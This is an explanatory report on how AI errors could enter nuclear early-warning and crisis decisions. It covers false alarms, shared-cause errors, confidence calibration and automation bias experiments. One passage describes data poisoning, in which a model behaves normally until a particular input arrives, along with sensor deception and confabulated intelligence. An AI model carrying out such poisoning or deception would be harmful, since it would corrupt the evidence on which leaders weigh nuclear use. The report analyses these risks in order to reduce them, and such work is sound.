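# AI errors in nuclear crisis decisions: how people act on machine output, and how crisis communication could contain mistakes

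## How a missile warning reaches a leader, and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to warn, command and restrain its nuclear forces. The US system consists of roughly 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the equipment, or its design, dates from the Cold War, and the Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and replacement to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. The replacements will arrive while armed forces are using artificial intelligence for many other tasks, from sorting satellite pictures to proposing targets. Some of that software already works close to the nuclear system, and some may end up inside it.

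Very few people want a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that decision. A system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot complete an action without a human decision. What risk does AI add if a person still gives the order?

A leader cannot see a missile attack and relies on officers to describe it. The officers read screens that show how computers have interpreted signals from distant satellites and radars. An error at any step can reach the leader looking like a fact, with a few minutes left to question it.

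### From the satellite to the launch order

Early warning means detecting a possible missile attack and assessing whether it is real. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how infrared satellites first detect the heat from a missile's engines during its boost phase, the first minutes of flight. Ground radars then pick the missile up in mid-course. The main radar sites are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

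NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reads these signals, as does US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The table follows *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), in which Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed what both commands and the president would do after a launch from Russia.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
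| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume and sends the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
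| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute and proves his identity with codes |
| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare their missiles |
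| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

On Blair's schedule, the president hears a recommended nuclear option around minute ten. That is about when the radars can first confirm that anything is coming, and possibly several minutes before they do. The early part of the conversation relies on satellite data and the warning teams' stated confidence.

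The conversation is a scripted conference call. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a series of such calls. The first is for assessing the warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the indications grow stronger, and the last is for overseeing the sending of orders. Senior advisers are supposed to join, but according to Blair they sometimes fail to get on the line in time, in exercises and in real events, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. None of them has a vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to a 1948 National Security Council paper.

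Estimates of the president's share of the half-hour vary. Blair's sequence allows seven minutes at most between the first briefing and the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on launch authority cites analysts who allow less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. These figures partly measure different things. Lewis counts the time for weighing options, while the estimate of under ten minutes also covers absorbing the information.

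Missiles from a submarine close to the American coast might arrive in half the time, about fifteen minutes. Blair gives no separate schedule for that case, but by his figures ten minutes pass before deliberation starts, and about five more pass between the president's decision and the first American missile leaving its silo. Together these steps take about fifteen minutes, which leaves no time for judgment if the aim is to launch before impact. Officers would presumably skip or shorten steps, so the real sequence might be faster.

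The deadline comes from a choice of policy. Missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a president who wants to use them may have to fire before the incoming warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified records, traces how the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote options for launching on warning into the American war plan. Submarines at sea face no such deadline, and in Blair's timeline they begin firing only after the first Russian warheads have gone off. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that waiting until after an attack to respond gives leaders more time to understand events and lowers the chance of retaliating against a false alarm, but any real attack would land first, with catastrophic results. The US government does not say which course it would take, a policy Hays describes as deliberate ambiguity meant to keep an attacker guessing.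 Because a fast launch remains an option, the warning chain has to be able to support it. The arrangement is "not designed to debate the decision," according to Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA.

### Why warning centres want two kinds of sensor

The main technical defence against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which requires two sensors working on different physical principles to register the same event. In practice, this means infrared satellites and radar. Infrared sensors detect heat and light, while radar detects radio waves bouncing off solid objects. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may therefore trigger an infrared sensor, but it will not affect radar.

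Protection against false alarms depends far more on the independence of the satellite and radar channels than on their number. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each produce a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently of each other. Both will then be wrong on the same day only once in a million days, on average. Now suppose both streams of data pass through a single component, such as a computer or a communications line, that makes both show a false attack on one day in ten thousand. Joint false alarms become about a hundred times more frequent, and nearly all of them come from the shared component.

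Independence has other limits. The Pentagon has closed its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays and other analysts regard as an exploitable gap, so a missile arriving from the south might lack prompt radar confirmation. The United States is also adding many cheaper satellites to a handful of expensive ones. The older satellites have passed a formal nuclear certification, meant to rule out ambiguity and error in the command chain, but many of the newer ones have not. Hays thinks an indication from the certified satellites might be enough to wake the president. He asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from the rest but doesn't have an answer, and the rules for certification are classified.

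Two sensors also cannot catch the error of mistaking a harmless rocket launch for an attack. Satellite and radar will both detect the rocket correctly, but neither can show why it was launched.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training tape simulating one had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert within minutes. Hays recounts that the alarm had by then triggered a threat assessment conference, but it never escalated to a missile attack conference.

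In June 1980 a failing computer chip in communications equipment put false counts of incoming missiles on the displays at American command posts. This time the counts helped expose the error because they changed erratically and differed between command posts. The sensors had again detected nothing.

In both cases the sensors worked, and the fault was in the equipment that carried or displayed their findings. Duty officers could recover by bypassing that equipment and asking the stations directly.

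In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts that the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe the alarm because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, and he knew that the system was new and little tested. His best evidence at the time was his idea of how a nuclear war would start, which no sensor could have supplied. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Ground radars never picked up any missiles, and investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for departing from procedure.

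On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. After several minutes of tracking, the crews could tell that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The radar had worked correctly, but the crews treated the research flight as a possible attack because Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached them. Accounts differ on how seriously the Russian command took the episode.

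In each of the four cases, someone caught the error using evidence that the fault had not affected: the raw sensor reports in 1979 and 1980, a judgment about strategic plausibility in 1983, and a few more minutes of trajectory data in 1995. A useful test for any new software in the warning chain is whether people can still get that kind of evidence when the software is in use.

### Where AI sits now, and where it might go

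Computers have processed nuclear warnings since the 1950s, when the American air defence network SAGE used them to turn radar returns into aircraft tracks. By the 1970s, automated routines were picking missile plumes out of the background in satellite data. The Institute for Security and Technology, the California think tank where Cortino and Murphy work, says AI has been integral to nuclear weapons operations for decades. That is true if AI is defined broadly but a little misleading if it is defined narrowly. Messmer separates rule-based programs, which give the same answer each time and whose logic an engineer can retrace, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose reasoning is hard to reconstruct. The older systems are rule-based, while the current debate is mostly about neural networks.

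Nearly all the uses of AI under discussion are decision-support systems, which gather, sort or interpret information, or propose options, for a human who makes the decision. They could enter the chain at several points, and the evidence for each varies widely in quality.

AI can first enter when sensor data is processed. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American early-warning systems as semi-automated: machines detect and track objects, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation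 Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Public evidence is lacking that a neural network already helps decide whether an American missile warning is real.

There is a serious case for using AI in missile warning. Agahi notes that AI could compare a suspicious infrared signal with the signatures of past launches, or spot the odd readings of a failing sensor, which is roughly the help that the officers of 1980 needed. Hays and Messmer both argue that faster and clearer warning could give leaders more time, though it is less clear how much. In Blair's timeline, software could shorten the assessment in the first nine minutes, but it can't shorten the wait for radar, because a missile has to climb into a radar's field of view before the radar can detect it. If faster processing brings the president's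 briefing forward but the radars report no sooner, leaders gain extra minutes with evidence from only one sensor, and those minutes help only if people use them to wait for the second. Hays's first recommendation is to put resilience ahead of speed, partly because automated acceleration may bypass the sensors that corroborate a first indication.

A model that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data early into one assessment is useful, but it is also another shared component. An error in it can affect every later step. Officers would still be protected if they could check the separate readings, as they could in 1979. Keeping those readings visible seems to matter at least as much as the model's accuracy.

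Intelligence analysis is a second point where AI can enter, and it is already used there. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance imagery. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, Agahi writes, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly reduced targeting time. These uses were not nuclear, but intelligence analysis can also inform nuclear decisions. The Pentagon's list of NC3 functions, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, begins with "situation monitoring", a task that draws on classified intelligence, commanders' assessments and open sources as well as sensor data. An AI-written summary saying that a rival is dispersing its mobile missiles could therefore shape how a warning team reads an ambiguous signal a day later, even if the warning system itself contains no AI.

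The next stage is planning, where the evidence on AI consists mainly of stated intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Strategic Command already adapts its prepared strike plans during a crisis. Hays imagines software that would model how an adversary might respond to each American move, like a wargame in nearly real time, but this is still a proposal. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3, and most analysts want to confine it to supporting roles.

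AI that only supports human decisions can still be risky. Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 by risk, and the top category includes both a machine that launches without human authorisation and crisis decision support whose recommendations people treat as authoritative because they are short of time. In the second case, a human remains in the loop throughout. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias.

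The remaining route for AI errors lies entirely outside NC3. Writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in June 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer argued that conventional military AI can drive nuclear escalation because nuclear and conventional forces share so much equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If one side used AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that served both purposes, the other might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The Pentagon's large project to use AI to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services is also a conventional programme, though Hays considers its tools directly relevant to NC3. This seems the most likely route for an AI error to enter a nuclear crisis in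 the near term, because conventional forces are where militaries are using AI today.

Outsiders can check little of this. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a Strategic Command testing instruction that the Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction sets firm standards for some parts of the system. For example, a radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos must connect 99 per cent of the time to be rated fully satisfactory, and anything under 96 per cent is unacceptable. It remains unclear how the command would score the reliability of an AI algorithm in the same chain. Even insiders have trouble understanding the whole system. In 2019 General John Hyten, then in charge of Strategic Command, praised its resilience to Congress and added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you."

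### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is publicly known about AI in nuclear warning outside the United States. SIPRI's researchers state that all nine nuclear-armed countries are investing in military AI, but this is little evidence of what their warning systems use. No public account of AI in nuclear warning in China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea is as detailed as the American one, so confident claims that these countries do or do not use it deserve suspicion. Britain and France have joined the United States in a written commitment to human control, but that commitment leaves open what software informs the humans.

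Russia has the longest documented history of automation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it tested the communications link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter is the usual example of a doomsday machine, but it left the last step to a person, who would have known little beyond what the sensors indicated. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. This autonomy would apply after the weapon's release, so it is separate from the use of AI in the warning that precedes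 a decision.

The time available for a decision also differs between countries. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missile flight times between them are far shorter than the half-hour on which the American system depends. China has declared that it will never use nuclear weapons first. A government that really intends to wait for a nuclear attack before responding has less need to decide while the missiles are still in the air, so it would have more time to catch an error in its warning software before the error did irreversible harm.

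## How AI systems produce false or overconfident warnings

American warning officers have long spent much of their time on signals that turn out to be harmless. After the chip failure of June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system for the Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 78 to evaluate a possible threat to North America. Between January 1979 and June 1980, four signals led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up. Two came from bad data or equipment, and two from real objects: a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch with an unusual predicted path.

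Satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat. Machine learning could improve this trade-off between missed launches and false alarms, and there is decent evidence that it can for one narrow task. But it can also produce errors that are harder to spot than those of older systems, because a model that has learned to produce plausible output will tend to make plausible mistakes. In 1980, by contrast, a faulty chip put the digit 2 at random into message fields that should have read zero, and officers soon saw that the missile counts made no sense.

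### Learning without examples

A machine-learning model learns by adjusting internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. The Space Force's project to reduce false missile tracks had unusually good examples. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Missile tests and wars keep adding real launches to the logs. The model uses dozens of measured features to judge whether a track is real or false.

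No missile-warning system has ever recorded a nuclear attack. Developers can train a model on simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. The model may then fail when a live input differs from its training examples, for instance because the missile is a new type or a satellite has been damaged in a conventional war. A classifier with two labels has to assign one of them even to an unfamiliar object. Unless its designers add a separate check, the output doesn't show that the object was unfamiliar.

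Simulated attack data can also cause false warnings. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. The problem may be worse if developers train the model on simulated attacks, because a simulation that leaked into the warning system could match the training data more closely than a real attack would. Much depends on the model's input source, though. A model connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had the same evidence that the officers in 1979 got by asking the stations.

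Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, made a broader objection in a 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*: "AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty." He expected one to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. His claim about novelty is out of date as a statement about AI in general. By late 2026 leading models had solved mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades, so the solutions could not have been in their training data.

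That progress doesn't settle the question for missile warning, because people can check a proof and a model can make many attempts at one, while a warning centre has a few minutes and no way to look up the answer. Warning software may also be much narrower. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that when countries bring out new weapons, his company has to add them to the false-track software's training scenarios. A narrower version of Scharre's claim still seems right: a warning model may fail without notice on inputs unlike its training examples. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens.

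AI systems should be compared with people, who have no experience of nuclear attack either. In 1983, Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be false because he had a general idea of how a war would start. A modern language model, unlike a track classifier, has been trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy and could probably produce his argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. It is unclear whether it would do so reliably when the sensor data indicated an attack.

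### Invented, outdated and planted information

Language models can fail on easy material too. Suppose an analyst gives a model several hundred intelligence reports and asks for a page on a rival's missile forces. The model writes the page by repeatedly predicting likely text, and a sentence can be likely without any report supporting it. The page might state that launchers left their base on Tuesday when no report mentions a departure. The false sentence will read as fluently as the true ones around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls this confabulation, though "hallucination" is the more common term. Public tests for confabulation exist, but the memo recommends measuring it on data similar to what the model would handle on the job, which may be highly sensitive. A low error rate on public documents would be weak evidence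 that the model is reliable on intercepted messages.

A false statement invented by a language model can spread from one document to another. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers language models outside the nuclear system an underestimated risk. An analyst might use one for a routine assessment, and another office might use that assessment to plan nuclear options without knowing that a machine wrote part of it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in such work. He also judged the models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence analysis. Models have improved a lot since then, but the argument for disclosure still applies to good models because readers need to know what to check.

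Stale data causes a different error, in which every input was once correct. The false-track software compares objects with stored profiles of known missiles. If a country changes a missile and nobody updates the profile, the software gives an accurate track the wrong label. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit acknowledges existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". Merging sources makes this harder, since a radar reading may be seconds old and an intelligence report on the same launcher a week old. The Russian radar crews of 1995 had a similar problem because they were working without Norway's advance notice, and an AI with the same inputs would have had it too.

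An adversary can also cause errors on purpose. It might deceive a sensor, so that the software correctly processes a false signal, or tamper with the examples from which a model learns, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning is harder to find because the model can behave normally until it receives a particular kind of input. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that military contractors often have weak digital security, and describes how poisoned data could leave leaders unable to decide anything. A third party might want to cause a false alarm, but a nuclear rival would have little reason to fake its own attack, since the victim might retaliate. The rival would have more to gain from hiding a real attack or discrediting the warning system.

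### What a confidence score means

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit requested software that would produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Such scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. About nine in ten alerts scored at 90 per cent should turn out to be real. If only six in ten are, the system is overconfident.

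Checking whether an AI system's warnings are reliable requires many alerts whose true cause is known. The Space Force has such alerts for testing whether a system can identify a missile, but nobody has them for testing whether it can identify a nuclear attack, so a high score on the second task rests on simulation or on the designers' assumptions.

A score that is accurate in testing can also be badly wrong in use if real missiles are much rarer there than in the test data. Suppose developers test a detector on tracks, half of which are real missiles. It catches 99 per cent of the missiles and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other tracks, so 99.9 per cent of its alerts are correct. If the same detector, with the same error rates, is then used where only one track in 100,000 is a real missile, about 1 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

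### How much one alert should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the chance of an attack once an alert has arrived. It uses three numbers: the chance of an attack before the alert (the prior, *p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*).

Chance of attack after an alert = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real warning system, that an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 checks of the sky. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks when there is no attack. In ten million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a single alert is a real attack is therefore about 1 per cent, even though the sensor is right in 99.9 per cent of checks.

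If a second sensor of the same quality is added, and its errors are independent of the first's, both will detect 98 of the 100 attacks, but both will give a false alarm together only ten times in ten million checks. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is 98 out of 108, or about 91 per cent. This arithmetic underlies the American preference for confirming an infrared signal by radar.

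| Chance of attack beforehand | Evidence | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One alert | About 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two independent sensors agree | About 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Two sensors agree, but both signals pass through one faulty model | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 | One alert | About 91% |

In the third row, any fault in the model that creates a false alert on one channel also creates it on the other. The officers then see a single alert on two screens, and the agreement between the channels is no extra evidence that the alert is real.

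The last row shows the effect of a crisis. If leaders already put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, a single alert raises their estimate to about 91 per cent, the same level that alerts from two independent sensors would produce in calm times. That may be reasonable if the risk has risen that much. But if the true figure before the alert is still 1 in 100,000, leaders will be about 91 per cent sure of an attack that has a 1 per cent chance of being real. An invented sentence about launchers leaving their base could cause this error by raising leaders' initial estimate, without affecting the warning system.

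Warning rules may also loosen in a crisis. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modeled mathematically how false alarms could lead to war between the United States and Russia. They assume that in calm periods each country requires indications from both satellites and radar before considering a launch, and that in a crisis either one is enough. They acknowledge that analysts disagree about whether the two countries work this way. If they do, leaders would require less evidence in a crisis, when they are also readier to believe it.

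When an AI merges intelligence with sensor data, its score may already reflect reports of rising tension. An officer who sees a score of 60 per cent, and then judges the threat to be higher because things look bad that week, would be counting the same information twice. To avoid this, the officer would need to know how much of the score came from the sensors alone.

### When several sources become one assessment

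Shared-cause errors occur when a single fault produces the same mistake in several apparently separate sources. These errors predate AI. In 1979, according to the National Security Archive, the simulated attack appeared at the same time on screens at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's command centre. Officers in different places could report the same attack, but their reports amounted to only one piece of evidence because the data had a common origin. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure "could not be replicated".

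The failure of June 1980 was relatively easy to expose because the missile counts followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. An AI-written assessment might remove both clues, since it could describe a coherent attack and every command post would receive the same description. The only remaining check would be to compare the assessment with the sensor data, if officers still had access to it.

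Wehsener and colleagues warn that analysts and policymakers who use merged data often see only the output, without knowing which data went into it. Shanahan adds that one model's error can spread through others connected to it. If a first model mislabels a satellite image, a second may include the label in a summary, and a third may treat the summary as confirmation of a radar track. This could happen even if each model is working as designed. Buying the models from different companies would help less than it appears to if they were all trained on the same records.

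In the illustrative example, agreement between two independent sensors implies a 91 per cent chance of attack. If a shared fault caused only one in ten of each sensor's false alarms, that chance would fall to about 9 per cent. A single merged model would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a thousand times lower than either sensor's, to match two independent sensors.

After the 1980 incidents, Strategic Air Command changed its duty officer's instructions. Previously, the officer alerted the bomber crews on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, in most conditions, the officer first compared NORAD's processed data with data directly from the sensors. This was an easy fix, and a merged AI assessment would need a similar check.

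### The case that AI makes warnings more accurate

The best evidence that machine learning can instead reduce false warnings comes from the Space Force's false-track project. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, machine learning could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. At the rates Sodders gives, operators would face about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. With fewer false tracks to dismiss, officers would be less prone to mistakes from fatigue and have more attention for real ones.

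One limit of this result is that most of the sensor tracks would never have become an attack warning. Sodders also does not say how many of the 100,000 were real. If the sample had the same mix as the monthly traffic, about 83 were, and software that identified all 83 correctly could still miss up to 3.5 per cent of real events in the long run. It is also unclear what operators would see. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events shown to them, while Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would still show operators a track it had marked as doubtful. The second design is safer because a person can catch the software's mistake.

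Many researchers expect wider gains. Schwartz and Horowitz note that better early warning could reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms, which matters because an enemy might be tempted to attack if the system seemed likely to miss it. Scharre accepts part of this case. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), CNAS's summary of an article he wrote with Michael Depp, says that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if militaries implement it properly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp write that, for now, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

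With the illustrative numbers, improving sensors' accuracy helps less than keeping them independent. If software cut a sensor's false alarms by 80 per cent, a single alert in calm times would imply about a 5 per cent chance of attack, up from 1 per cent. With two independent sensors, the same improvement in each would make joint false alarms 25 times rarer. But if both sensors still shared the fault that occurs once in 10,000 checks, the improvement would make little difference, and an alert from both would still imply only about a 9 per cent chance of attack.

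AI could therefore do the most good as a checker that leaves the original sources separate. After 1980, NORAD added programs that traced each warning message through its preparation to check that the outgoing message matched the incoming data. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which its staff previously could not see. Modern software could do much more of this checking, for example by looking for simulated attack data in a live channel or conflicts between radar and satellite data. Such a checker would waste some time when it objected wrongly, but a false attack assessment could do far more harm.

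### Testing without a nuclear attack

Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so engineers can estimate a warning model's false-alarm rate in peacetime by running it alongside the officers, without showing them its output, and counting its warnings. That rate may not hold in a crisis, when rivals would be moving forces and perhaps jamming sensors. Real launches can show how well the model detects missiles, but not how well it recognises an attack, because no nuclear missile attack has yet taken place.

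Engineers can still learn a good deal about how a model fails. They could leave a class of missile out of the training data, then see whether the model's confidence falls when tested on that class. They could corrupt a single data source and check whether the model uses the others to correct its assessment. They could also replay the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, though developers know these cases so well that a model may have learned the answers.

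Lin considers a use of AI safer if people have time to review the output, if they can compare it with a known truth, and if the rest of the system can keep working without it. False-track filtering meets the second condition and perhaps the third, since the Space Force planned to add it without disturbing the existing processing. A merged judgment that an attack is under way would meet none of the three if officers came to depend on it. Lin also considers AI poorly suited to judging intent because there is no clear truth to test its judgments against.

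In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that governments should set a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, and suggest one in ten million per year as an example. They borrow the idea from nuclear power regulation. Confirming such a figure with 95 per cent confidence by observation alone would take about 30 million years without an accident.

Saltini and Pan propose an event tree. It starts with an error, such as a model inventing threat data, and follows the safeguards that might stop it. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may check the original source. Analysts estimate how often each safeguard fails and combine the estimates. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If one model supplies two of the safeguards, so that those two always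 fail together, all three fail once in 10,000 times.

Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to quantify these risks with confidence, and that the methods are weakest on human and organisational failings. The Federation of American Scientists' memo therefore calls for tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The risk depends both on how often a model makes errors and on whether operators catch those errors or act on them.

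## How people judge machine output under time pressure

People misjudge machines in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

Governments worry mostly about automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI under which they should train personnel to guard against this bias. The few experiments on military and nuclear decisions have found signs of both tendencies, sometimes in the same people.

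### Two opposite errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A warning officer would make an error of commission by reporting an attack because of a high AI score while the radars showed nothing. Overlooking a radar track that the software had not highlighted would be an error of omission. Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous. Officers who distrust a checking program might ignore its correct warning that an apparent attack matches a training tape.

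People who can't tell good machine output from bad can accept less of the bad only by rejecting more of the good. Suppose an AI system gives 100 assessments, of which 90 are right, and an officer rejects 20 of them at random. On average, the officer accepts eight wrong assessments and rejects 18 right ones. If a superior then urges more scepticism and the officer rejects 50 at random, the officer accepts on average only five wrong assessments but rejects 45 right ones. Comparing each assessment with the sensor readings could reduce both errors, because the officer would then reject mostly wrong assessments.

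The two errors also have different consequences. Accepting a false warning could start a nuclear war. If the United States dismissed a true one, it could lose its silo-based missiles, though its submarines at sea could still retaliate. Some excess scepticism may therefore be justified when a leader is deciding whether to launch, but it is harder to defend when the software is used to find a faulty sensor.

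### A mistaken AI in a simulated missile crisis

The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis summarised in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. It put 113 volunteers in a position modelled on Stanislav Petrov's, with the large difference that they had to decide whether to launch an attack rather than whether to report one, as Petrov did.

Each volunteer worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises they learned whether North Korea had launched.

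One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a specialised military language model, although Tao had manipulated its content. The AI was reliable in all four early crises for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once, giving a plainly low-risk situation a high score. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

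Among volunteers whose AI had been reliable so far, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean eleven, three and four launches. This is fair evidence that a reliable AI made people more likely to launch, but poor evidence of how much more likely, since a few different decisions would have changed the ratio a lot.

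It is debatable how irrational the launchers were. They had about four seconds per indicator if they read all 25, and the AI had been right all four times before. Deferring to a reliable tool can be sensible when there is no time to check it. But the AI's assessment drew on the same 25 indicators, so it added no evidence of an attack, and four successes are a weak basis for a nuclear strike. The experiment also had no group that got the same assessment from a human expert, so, as Tao acknowledges, people might have deferred just as much to a person.

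The result for the group that had seen a failure is encouraging, and Tao recommends including simulated AI failures in operators' training. However, the final crisis contained only a false warning, so volunteers who had learned to check the AI would have held fire, and so would those who had decided to ignore it. Seeing the failure may therefore have reduced automation bias by causing algorithm aversion. To find out, the experiment would also need a crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading.

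### Hurry, workload and a good record

An officer can read the software's score in a few seconds. Comparing it with satellite and radar data takes longer, especially when there are many sources. In Blair's timeline, warning teams have about three minutes to report. An officer who skips the comparison still reports on time, so the omission may go unnoticed until the software is wrong.

None of the military experiments described here isolates the effect of time pressure, for instance by giving one group more time than another on the same task, so the evidence comes mainly from other work. Tao cites a large literature on automation bias in aviation, healthcare and industrial control, and notes that mental workload increases this bias.

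A machine's good record can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. These extra errors can cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose a warning system raises ten false alarms a year, and officers who are used to its mistakes catch nine. An improved version raises only two, but officers have come to trust it and catch only one, so they still miss one false alarm a year.

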